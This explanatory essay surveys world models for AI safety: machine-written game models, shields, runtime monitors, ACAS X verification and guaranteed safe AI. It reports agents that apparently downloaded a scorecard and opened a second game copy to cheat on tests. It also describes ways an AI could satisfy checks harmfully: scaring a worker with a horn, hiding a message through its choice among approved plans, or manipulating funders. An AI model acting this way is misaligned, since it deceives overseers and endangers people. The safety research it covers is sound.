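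The agent sometimes passed the replay tests without understanding the game. Rodionov let it override visual details that its program couldn't explain, with a warning each time. In one game, an agent with replay tests scored 4.8%, while the version with only a description scored 90.6%. He attributes this to tunnel vision, in which an agent keeps working within a mistaken idea of the game.

The program didn't confine the agent's plans either, because the agent was instructed to use its planner but not forced to. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov describes earlier development, during which one agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material from the web. Another seems to have opened a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without using up those in its original game. Rodionov discarded the affected results and closed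 these loopholes. Restricting the world model to the puzzle doesn't restrict the language model that writes it, which can still plan to search the web or run other programs.

### When the machine adds a concept

Some systems also choose their own concepts. In symbolic robot models these are *predicates*, statements such as In(Box, Hall) that are either true or false. Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention VisualPredicator, a 2024 system by Liang and others that combines visual perception with symbolic reasoning to learn abstract models for robot planning.

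OPINE-World shows how a machine can discover that it needs a new concept. Its games contain no randomness, so the same action in the same situation should always have the same result. When the results vary, the system looks for a property that separates them. It measures its progress by *entropy*. For a push that either works or fails, entropy is 0 when the result is certain and 1 when both results are equally likely.

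In the original warehouse log, the entropy of a push through D2 is 0.47. Separating morning from afternoon lowers the average to 0.36. If a camera saw something in the doorway during all 100 failures and none of the successes, a predicate such as Clear(D2) would lower the entropy to 0, so a system that looks for the best separation would choose it.

The machine would thus put the packer back into the model indirectly, through the new predicate Clear. Engineers could use this predicate to protect her by forbidding pushes while the doorway is occupied. But the planner could also use Clear(D2) as a subgoal and learn that sounding the horn makes it true.

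This is still a good moment for a person to check the model, because reviewing one new predicate is much less work than reading an entire program. Engineers can ask what was in the doorway before they let the robot plan with the new predicate. The advantage disappears if the machine adds thousands of predicates.

### People write the rules, and a network recognises the objects

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) left much less to the machine. People supply the full list of concepts and every rule about how the world changes. A neural network learns only to recognise the concepts in an image.

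The system plans towards goals in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. F means "eventually", G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The warehouse's delivery goal and a version of its fire-exit rule would look like this:

F In(Box, Store) ∧ G (In(Box, Hall) → X ¬In(Box, Hall))

The box must eventually reach the Store, and whenever it is in the Hall, it must leave on the next step. The three-step plan satisfies both conditions, while a plan that stops with the box in the Hall satisfies neither.

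To search for a plan, the system gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In one version, "eventually" takes the highest value over time and "always" takes the lowest. If "the box is in the Store" has the values 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.9 at four successive moments, "eventually in the Store" scores 0.9. The planner then adjusts the actions bit by bit to raise the score of the whole formula.

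The researchers compared this system with a neural world model in two grid games. In one, the agent has to avoid lava and press a button to open a door. The researchers then changed this game so that the door kept opening and closing, and crushed any agent caught underneath. After people replaced the rules, the symbolic system solved 94.9% of the new problems without retraining. The neural model, which had no rules to replace, solved 7.2%. In a sliding puzzle that required the shortest possible plan, the symbolic system scored 100% and the neural model scored 3.6%. These results measure the value of complete and correct rules, which the researchers could write because the games were small, fully visible and free of chance.

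Correct rules can still fail if the network doesn't recognise what they refer to. One training rule was that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. A network can satisfy this rule by never reporting an agent. Andreoni and colleagues had to change the training method to prevent this, because recognition was poor without the change. A warehouse network could similarly satisfy "never push while a person is in the doorway" by never reporting a person. Engineers wouldn't find this mistake by reading the rules, but they could by testing the network on labelled images, as the researchers did.

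*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write the rules in a formal language and that a model checker look for violations of the specification. In the paper's example, a delivery robot has never seen forklifts on a rarely used shortcut, so its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, and a proof based on this model would approve it. Delgrange therefore wants the verifier to treat routes with too little data as uncertified. He presents this as a research agenda and has not yet tested the complete system.

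### Has anyone read these programs?

Researchers in these studies mostly used automatic tests to check the programs, but a few also looked at the code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared the program their system, PoE-World, wrote for Montezuma's Revenge with WorldCoder's. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines, which a person could read in a few minutes, but it wrongly let the player fly around the map. WorldCoder also tended to add features the game doesn't have, such as an ability to fire bullets. PoE-World's program handled platforms and ladders correctly, but it had over 4,000 lines.

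In OPINE-World, researchers inspected some of the programs to find out why certain versions needed expensive repairs. They found that the language model had sometimes divided objects into the wrong types while the objects' behavior was still uncertain. Rodionov published his agents' programs, but his study reports no human review of the code, only automatic tests and scores.

Neither team that inspected programs reports how long it took or what share of the errors it found. Checking was also easier because the researchers knew the games, so they could see at once that a flying player was a mistake. In a program about an office or a hospital, a wrong rule might look reasonable.

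As with Cyc's facts, people can't judge a long program one line at a time. In PoE-World, the effect of each small program depends on its weight and on what the others predict. Someone could agree with all 4,000 lines and still not know what the combined model will predict.

### Compressing the world into readable code

In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis proposes an automated process that would compress a large and varied collection of data into a readable, symbolic world model, without building an agent to use it. People would then consult the model for knowledge, such as how to enhance human intelligence or make AI safe.

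Ruthenis's main argument is that good compression requires good concepts. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 boxes of 20 types, and a full description of one box takes 300 characters. Describing every box separately takes 300,000 characters. Describing each type once takes 6,000, and adding a two-character code for each box brings the total to 8,000. A sufficiently powerful compressor would therefore identify the types of box without being given a list of them in advance. Ruthenis believes the whole world has this kind of layered structure, and that its shortest complete description would record each shared fact only once.

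The machine might still use concepts that nobody understands. To discourage this, Ruthenis would measure the length of the description in a language people know, such as Python. The process could switch to an unfamiliar language if that saved space, but it would first have to define that language in Python, and the definition would count towards the total length. A definition that used a neural network would be long, since a million 16-bit numbers add two megabytes. He expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that people could follow, much as they learn new physics from a textbook.

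However, short code can be hard to read. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible program produce notoriously unreadable code, and Ruthenis expects some of the same problem here. A compressor would also save space by merging facts that match only by coincidence, such as a box's weight and its shelf number when the two happen to be equal.

Ruthenis divides the project into three problems:

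- *Abstraction-learning* is finding the higher-level thing that many details have in common, such as the cell that a set of molecules makes up. He considers the theory well developed.
- *Truesight* is recognising a familiar thing in unfamiliar data. The front page of a newsletter refers to different events every day, so no fixed link between its text and the world stays correct. He had an idea of the solution, but no formal version.
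- *Dataset-assembly* is sorting raw data into examples of the same kind of thing. A program needs such examples to learn a concept, but it needs concepts to find the examples. He had only preliminary ideas about this.

One reader doubted that a model could choose what to learn without wanting anything, because there are endless facts to discover about even a wrinkled shirt. Ruthenis answered that people could choose for it by selecting the data. Another reader pointed out that predicting the world means predicting the people in it, and that a detailed enough simulation might contain agents with their own aims. Ruthenis suggested leaving people out of the data when the goal is, for example, a medical treatment. The reader replied that nearly everything we observe contains traces of people's choices.

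A third reader cited a theorem by Shane Legg implying that powerful predictors have to be complex. Ruthenis compared his planned model to Wikipedia, which is too complex for anyone to hold in mind but easy to use one article at a time.

Ruthenis expected machines to do everything except the last step, understanding the finished model. People could then read just the modules they needed, perhaps with help from language models. One reader doubted that machines could do the other steps before they could do AI research in general, and by then a plan for human researchers would be of little use. The reader expected uninterpretable AI to stay ahead until then, because developers can buy more computing power faster than they can increase the supply of skilled people.

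Even if machines did the rest, people would still have to read the result, and how much they would have to read depends on their purpose. If a person can check 200 lines of code an hour, PoE-World's 4,000 lines would take 20 hours, and a program a million times as long would take about 10,000 working years. Someone looking for a medical treatment might need only a few weeks to read the relevant modules. But someone who wants to be sure that a planner couldn't use the model to manipulate people would have to read every module, because any unread one might contain the knowledge that makes manipulation possible.

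## Can a hand-written model guard an agent that plans by other means?

People who want protection from a few known dangers can write a small model that covers only those dangers and let the agent plan by any method. A *shield* then uses the small model to block or replace any action that could be unsafe, so people may not need to read the agent's own world model.

### Solving a safety game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed this method for agents that learn by trial and error. People supply a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of how the world may respond to each action. The model is *nondeterministic*, meaning it lists every possible response without giving probabilities. A computer then treats the situation as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary opponent chooses among the possible responses.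 The agent wins if it never breaks the rule.

Take the warehouse's fire-exit rule, under which a box that enters the Hall must leave at the next step. Suppose that pushes through door D1 always work, but pushes through D2 may fail because the packer may be in the way. The game has four states:

| State | Push towards the Store | Push back towards the Dock | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the Dock | Hall | Not possible | Dock |
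| Box just arrived in the Hall | Store or Exit blocked | Dock | Exit blocked |
| Box in the Store | Not possible | Hall or Store | Store |
| Exit blocked (box still in the Hall) | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The computer starts with the three states in which nobody has broken the rule. It removes any state where no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here it removes nothing, because the box can stay in the Dock or the Store, and the robot can always push it from the Hall back to the Dock. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state. In the Hall, the only such action is pushing the box back to the Dock, so the fire exit stays clear, but no box ever reaches the Store.

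In the original log, however, 5% of pushes through D1 failed. Once the model includes that possibility, a push back might leave the box in the Hall, so the computer strikes out the Hall. The shield must then also forbid the push from the Dock into the Hall, although that push doesn't break any rule. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example of looking ahead. A water tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield won't open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve can close.

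To get boxes delivered, the engineers need a more informative model. They could repair D1, put a camera at D2, and assume that a push through a clear doorway always works. The shield could then allow the last push whenever the doorway is clear.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacing choices works even with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. But an agent whose unsafe choices are replaced during training may never learn to avoid them, so engineers have to leave the shield on after training.

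The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block while a shield, computed in two seconds, kept the car away from the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

The shield's guarantee depends on the small model. If the world does something the model excludes, the game counts as won by definition, and the guarantee no longer holds.

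### Noticing that the model has failed

A system can at least test whether its model still fits how things behave. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer start from a proof that a machine is safe as long as it and its surroundings behave as the model describes. They then use a theorem prover to turn the model into arithmetic tests that a computer can run while the machine operates.

Their simplest example is also a water tank. The controller acts at least every ε seconds, and the proof allows any inflow up to (m − x)/ε, where m is the tank's capacity and x the current level. With a capacity of 100 litres, a level of 90 and two seconds between actions, the limit is 5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three tests:

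- The *controller monitor* checks whether the proof covers the chosen action. An inflow of 6 litres per second fails.
- The *model monitor* checks whether the latest readings fit the model. After two seconds at 4 litres per second, the tank should contain 98 litres.
- The *prediction monitor* checks whether an action would stay safe if the physics differed from the model by a stated amount. If an unknown flow might add 1 litre per second, an inflow of 5 could bring the level to 102, so the limit falls to 4.

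A monitor built from an exact model would raise an alarm at a reading of 97.9 litres, so engineers normally build the expected sensor errors and disturbances into the model. When a test fails, the system switches to a fallback, such as closing the valve. Mitsch and Platzer can prove that the fallback works only if they know a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Without that limit, the tank could overflow between two readings, and no controller could prevent it.

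The tests can be hard to read. The model monitor for the water tank contains 32 arithmetic and logical operators, while the one for a car that must obey changing speed limits contains 19,850. An engineer would do better to read the model and trust the theorem prover to have translated it correctly.

A more serious limitation is that a monitor can compare only quantities in the model, so it can detect a wrong prediction but not that the modellers forgot something they cared about. If the box arrives in the Store on schedule, every reading matches the model, even if the box hit the packer on the way. The nondeterministic model of door D2 would also be consistent with every morning's failures, because it allows any push through that door to fail.

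### Acting without a valid model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer combine these tests with a learning agent and call the method *justified speculative control*. While the latest observation fits the model, the agent may choose only actions that the proof covers. When it doesn't fit, the agent may choose any action.

Removing the restrictions makes sense once the model has failed, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe, and the forbidden ones may include the only way out of danger.

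Fulton and Platzer tried the method on a simulated car that had to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they tested the agents from 12,848 starting situations:

| Agent | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to proven actions | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unrestricted | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The restriction prevented every crash, but the restricted agent nearly always braked so much that it lost the car ahead. In the paper's results, it did this more than five times as often as the unrestricted agent, although the text states that it did so less often. Both agents used a very simple learning method and drove badly, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same restriction would reduce a good driver's performance.

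The researchers then deliberately violated the model's assumptions by shifting the car's position at random in 5% of steps. The restricted agent crashed from five starting situations and the unrestricted one from 10,561. Rewarding the agent for returning to situations that fit the model helped slightly, reducing crashes from 41 to 34 at the highest level of disturbance. A follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, addresses environments that need more than one model and proposes ways to update a model without losing the proof.

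Sometimes no safe fallback exists. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but if it stops in the Hall, its box blocks the fire exit. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and an airliner in flight can't stop. The system therefore has to detect trouble while it still has a safe option. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that an automated vehicle must keep checking whether the conditions of its safety tests, such as good visibility and reliable sensors, still hold, and must work out what any change means for safe driving.

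### Checking the advice that pilots receive

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) tests this approach in aviation. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, takes its advice to pilots from a huge precomputed table that people can't read, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues wrote a much smaller model of two aircraft flying straight towards a possible collision. For each type of advice, they defined a *safe region* of positions and speeds, and proved that a pilot who follows the advice from within it will stay at least 500 feet horizontally or 100 feet vertically from the other aircraft.

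They then compared these regions with the table at about 649 billion points. The advice was either safe or impossible to improve on at 97.7% of the points, assuming that pilots take three seconds to react. In some encounters, the aircraft are already too close for any manoeuvre to work. At the other 2.3%, or about 15 billion points, different advice would have been better according to the small model.

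In one of these cases, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descended at the same rate. If both had carried on, they would have passed each other's altitude well before they met. Following the table's advice to stop climbing would have levelled the first aircraft off in the path of the second and led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the mistake mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving those estimates.

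The 2.3% overstates the danger in one respect, because the small model assumes that the pilot follows the first advice indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice every second. But the other 97.7% isn't guaranteed to be safe, because the model also assumes perfect sensors and excludes turns. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed one major restriction by letting both aircraft make their own decisions during the encounter.

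This kind of check takes much skilled work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that people spent hundreds of hours guiding the theorem prover through the earlier ACAS X proof. It offers a way to derive the safe regions automatically. Jeannin and colleagues also proposed using the regions in flight, so that a shield could replace unsafe advice before it reached the pilot.

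A safety system can work as designed and still not help if its design restricts when it can issue warnings or instructions. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) worked as designed, but altitude limits prevented it from giving the pilots instructions to avoid the helicopter. The helicopter had no built-in traffic alerts.

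Investigators concluded that versions of ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk. ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) reports that the NTSB wants new and existing aircraft to use it. But a better model doesn't help at heights where the rules turn its advice off. The NTSB therefore also wants the airliner version to give advice at lower heights, and has objected to legislation that would require only a feasibility study.

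### Rules for following another car

In Fulton and Platzer's model, the gap between a car and the one ahead must be at least v²/(2b), where v is the speed at which the gap is closing and b is how hard the car can brake. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 10 metres.

Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, proposed a more detailed set of rules in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its rule for following a car allows for a late reaction and for hard braking by the car ahead. In a simplified version of this rule, suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the rear car reacts after half a second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 10 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the front car can brake at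 no more than 8 metres per second squared, it needs at least 25 metres to stop. A gap of 25 metres, the difference between the two distances, is therefore enough.

Engineers can use the calculation to check manoeuvres that a neural network proposes, because it doesn't depend on how the rear car plans its route. Its result does vary with what the other driver can do. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs the full 50 metres. A rule that always required 50 metres would cover this case, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

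Engineers can also apply such a check before the car goes on the road. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes both options. During a drive, a shield can choose the permitted action that the network rates most likely to be right. Before deployment, a verifier can search the model for situations in which the network would choose a forbidden action. If it finds none, the car no longer needs a shield to check its choices, but it still needs a way to detect when the road doesn't match the model. The search is harder with realistic models because their safety conditions are more complicated.

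### How much performance a shield costs

A shield can improve performance when obeying the rule helps with the task. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a simulated agent that had to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. With either shield, the agent soon earned high rewards and fell in only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually did reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

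*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar benefits for agents that learn from recorded data and can't experiment. With little data, shielded agents did better, especially in their worst results. With enough data, agents did about equally well on these tasks with or without a shield.

A rule can hinder the agent much more when it blocks the easiest route to the goal. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a nine-cell grid, starting opposite its goal. Hand-written rules banned the cube from the centre cell unless it had first visited another cell. The robot planned with a learned world model, and a checker discarded any step that the model predicted would break the rules.

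The robot completed 99.8% of its tasks without the rules and 66.2% with them. With the rules, it kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, nearly six times as often as without them. Task completion fell partly because a robot that broke the rules could lose permission to move. When the researchers penalized violations instead of forbidding them, the robot completed 95.8% of its tasks but obeyed the rules much less often.

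Most of the remaining violations came from the learned model, not the rules. When the researchers gave the checker the cube's true position and motion, the robot obeyed in 93% of runs. The learned model's average error was 3 centimetres, but in the worst 1% of cases it was at least 19, more than the width of a cell. A rule requiring the robot to leave the centre cell applied 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there. Adding a safety margin of 4 centimetres raised obedience to 88.7% and also improved success at the task.

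Even this simple ban could be read in two ways. The robot obeyed it in 94.8% of runs if only the middle of the cube had to stay out of the centre cell, but the same movements obeyed it in only 65.5% if no part of the cube could enter. The warehouse engineers would face the same choice if they banned the robot from the packer's workspace, and they would have to apply the ban to the whole box to protect her legs.

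Developers can also build a shield without a hand-written model. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a neural network that learns to estimate how much harm an action will lead to. The shield keeps expected harm within a set limit, but this guarantee covers only the average and depends on how accurate the estimate is. Without a hand-written model, people also have no short list of assumptions to check.

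### Which dangers can a shield prevent?

Alshiekh and colleagues' method works only with rules whose violation happens at a definite moment. Examples include "The robot never touches a person", speed limits, spending limits and bans on entering certain places. "The packer eventually gets a break" doesn't qualify, because the break might still come, however long she has waited. Engineers can solve this by adding a deadline, such as 11 a.m.

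Shields are particularly well suited to preventing collisions. Sensors can measure distance and speed, physics limits how fast these can change, and the danger usually lasts only seconds. A small model can therefore cover the danger without describing why people are there or what they want.

But an agent can learn to satisfy a shield in a harmful way. If the warehouse shield allows pushes only through a clear doorway, the robot can still use its horn to scare the packer out of the way first. The engineers could limit how often it uses the horn, but they would have to notice the problem, and the robot might find another way to scare her.

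Persuasion is much harder to prevent. Suppose an AI that runs a laboratory sends progress reports to its funders, and a shield must stop it from manipulating them. The harm is a change in someone's beliefs, which no sensor can measure directly. The shield would also need a model of how readers might respond to each report. Under a cautious model, almost any report might mislead someone, so the shield would block almost all of them. A more permissive model would require a theory of persuasion detailed enough to separate honest arguments from manipulative ones, which nobody has.

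People can still restrict how the AI communicates, for example by limiting it to one report a month on a fixed form that shows only instrument readings. This would give the AI fewer chances to manipulate the funders, but it might still choose experiments because their readings will look impressive.

Effects that take years to appear cause another problem, because small errors in the model add up. In the water tank, an unknown flow of 1 litre per second changes the level by only 2 litres between readings. Over an hour without readings, it would add up to 3,600 litres, or 36 times the tank's capacity. The controller can avoid this by measuring the level often and correcting it, but that doesn't work for a harm that nobody can measure until years after the action that caused it.

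Limits on short-term changes don't necessarily prevent large long-term ones. If a shield let a recommendation system increase a user's interest in a topic by up to 1% a day, that interest could be nearly 38 times as strong after a year without the system breaking the rule. A limit on the total change would prevent this, but only if engineers could measure the user's interests and separate the system's influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

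## What do guaranteed safe AI proposals require of the world model?

Shields work best against dangers that sensors can measure and that last only seconds. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name *guaranteed safe AI* to a family of proposals that aim to extend similar protection to much more capable AI systems and to any harm that people can define. These proposals leave the AI's reasoning unrestricted and rely on a world model to show that the results will be acceptable.

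### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model predicts what the AI's outputs will do, the safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier works out how well the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. In the paper's notation, the verifier calculates or estimates

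ψ(π, m)

where π is the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions), m is the world model, and ψ is a score between 0 and 1. The system qualifies if the score falls within a range that people have decided to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should choose this range through public deliberation, as it does for the risks of other dangerous technologies.

Suppose the warehouse engineers require that at most 1% of deliveries end with the box in the Hall, which is the fire exit. In their model, a push succeeds 95% of the time at door D1 and 90% at D2. If the robot tries each door at most once, the box ends up in the Hall with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%, so the verifier rejects the policy. If the robot can try D2 a second time, the probability falls to 0.95 × 0.10² = 0.95%, and the verifier approves the policy.

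But before noon, when the packer is at work, pushes through D2 succeed only 80% of the time. The true probability is then 3.8% (0.95 × 0.20²), almost four times the limit. The verifier's calculation is correct, but its guarantee is false every morning because the model is wrong.

To prevent this, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can't be exact. The model can leave out everything else, so a rule about the fire exit doesn't require a model of what is in the boxes. But a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a very detailed model, because almost any fact about the world could determine whether advice does harm.

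### The AI can stay opaque

The framework doesn't restrict how developers build the AI or what it knows. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* describes an earlier plan of Dalrymple's that was stricter in this respect. Under that plan, people first write the world model and their most important moral requirements in a formal language. They then train a neural network to find strategies inside that model, much as a chess program learns to play within the rules of chess, and verify the result. A network trained only in such a model could not learn about anything missing from it.

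In the 2024 framework, the AI could be a language model trained on millions of books about people. The verifier would approve a plan with a harmful purpose if the world model predicted no violation, as with the delivery meant to block a guard's way out. So the world model limits which plans people approve, but not which plans the AI can come up with.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reason for checking an AI's plans against a separate world model instead of trying to understand the AI. Writing down how the world works may be easier than understanding a skilled agent's strategy, just as the rules of chess fit on a page while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. They acknowledge that this may vary by field.

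An opaque AI could also misuse its freedom to choose among safe plans. If 1,024 delivery schedules all pass, the AI can send a hidden ten-bit message through its choice, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, suggests requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one, so that it could only give that answer or decline to answer. In the warehouse, the engineers could ask for the fastest safe schedule and settle ties alphabetically. But proving that no faster schedule exists is usually much harder than proving that one is safe, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

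### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The warehouse examples here are additions.

| Level | World model | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | A network that copies recorded deliveries |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
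| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it takes trusted human models seriously | A network that proposes many models of the doors and gives the engineers' own model a reasonable probability |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-written, that human experts have fully audited | A program about rooms, doors and people, in which engineers have checked every rule |
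| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A model of the box with a proof that physics allows no movement the model excludes |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in all possible worlds | A proof that the software never commands a speed above 1 metre per second |

Level 5 is the most certain but very narrow. Without a world model, a proof can cover only what the AI outputs, not what happens afterwards. For example, it could show that the software never commands a robot to move faster than 1 metre per second, but the robot could still roll down a ramp faster than that.

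Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at level 4 or 5, because people who write a model themselves are likely to understand its assumptions and limits best. This seems too generous. The engineers wrote the warehouse model by hand, but nobody has derived it from physics, so by the paper's own definitions it could reach level 3 at most, and only if an audit caught the missing packer.

The paper also concedes that people may be unable to write accurate models of users, economies or ecosystems entirely by hand. It suggests having language models write these world models as programs, which could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people check them. Level 3 therefore depends on people reading the programs, which has proved difficult even for a 4,000-line program about a video game.

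Level 4 would require an enormous amount of computation. Engineers could reduce this by building the model in layers, as scientists do when they describe a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The specification would also have to keep the system within conditions where current physics is reliable.

A single system can mix levels, for example by using physics to model its sensors and a weaker model for social effects. But if the specification concerns harm to the packer, even a perfect model of the robot's sensors doesn't make up for a poor model of where she will walk.

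### Modelling people without predicting them

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose using a nondeterministic model instead, like the models behind shields. It would give each person a set of possible actions, and the verifier must show that the AI meets the specification whichever actions people take.

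This would correct the fire-exit calculation. Suppose the engineers replace the 90% success rate at D2 with "anywhere from 80% to 100%". The verifier must now assume 80%, so it rejects the policy with two attempts and approves one with three, for which the probability of blocking the exit is at most 0.95 × 0.20³ = 0.76%. The guarantee now holds all day. But the robot may push the box into the packer's legs three times, because neither the model nor the specification includes her.

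To protect her, the engineers have to add her to both. They might assume she can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot needs 1.5 seconds to notice her and stop, she could walk 3 metres in that time, so the robot must not move when she is closer than 3 metres plus the distance it travels before stopping. Since she works just inside the Store, the robot can't use D2 until she leaves.

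The engineers can give the robot back some freedom by shrinking the set of things the packer might do. If they assume that she never crosses a yellow line on the floor, the robot can work on the other side of it, but the proof no longer applies when she steps over the line to pick up a dropped pen. Nondeterminism lets engineers be cautious without understanding the packer, but it leaves the robot with fewer permitted actions. The trade-off is worse for conversation, since people might respond to a message in almost any way.

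The total behavior of a large group can be much easier to predict than the behavior of one person. If a million households each use 1 kilowatt of electricity on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and their choices are independent, their total use averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt, or 0.1%. This is why Ammann considers power grids a suitable use for guaranteed safe AI, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The calculation fails when households' choices are not independent, such as when many people boil kettles at half-time in a televised football match.

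### What would it take to show that DNA is safe?

The demands on a world model depend heavily on the wording of the specification, as a dispute about DNA synthesis shows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using their framework to stop machines from making DNA for dangerous viruses. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate its effects on a whole human body over years. A body contains about 36 trillion cells, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

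Ammann replies that a safety check doesn't need precise predictions. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. A computer could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling a patch of the cell's surface about 100 nanometres in radius. The check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Ammann calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*, because it includes everything that could happen and some things that couldn't.

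The check would still be extremely hard, and it would cover only some of the dangers. Dickson points out that DNA can also do harm if somebody inserts it directly into a cell's genome. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared one such biology proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's co-authors, suggests a simpler approach in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. Engineers would then need a model of the machine, but not of the human body. People would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and a scientist with a new, harmless sequence would have to wait for the board to approve it.

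### How often can the model be wrong?

Every world model can turn out to be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues include a simple way to allow for error. Suppose the verifier has proved that a policy is safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

because the proof applies as long as the model is right at every step.

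| Chance of error per step, ε | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |

If the warehouse robot makes one decision per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of error per step guarantees only a 37% chance that the robot gets through those 12 days safely. The real chance may be much higher, since many errors do no harm. But a guarantee that covers years requires an almost perfect model.

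The formula also requires ε to hold at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. For example, a model that is certain to fail exactly once in a million steps, at a random step, has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at any particular step but no chance of getting through all million.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't explain how to find ε. The obvious method is to watch the model and count its mistakes. If it makes none in N independent steps, engineers can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N. To establish an error rate of one in a million, they would have to watch 3 million steps without a mistake, which takes 35 days at one step per second. One in a billion would require 3 billion steps, which would take one robot 95 years or 100 robots about a year.

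Such a test is possible for a large fleet, but it can detect only mistakes about what the engineers measure, so a model that omits the packer could pass for 95 years. It also assumes that the future will resemble the test. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary safety testing, and warn that powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself. A capable planner might also seek out the model's rare errors.

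Another way to cope with a large ε is to ask for guarantees that cover less time. At one error in a million steps, the robot has at least a 99.6% chance of getting through an hour safely. The engineers could then stop it and verify it again before the next hour. But if they use the same model every time, the risk adds up as before, and after 278 hours the guarantee is back to 37%. Frequent checks help only if people find and fix the model's mistakes between checks.

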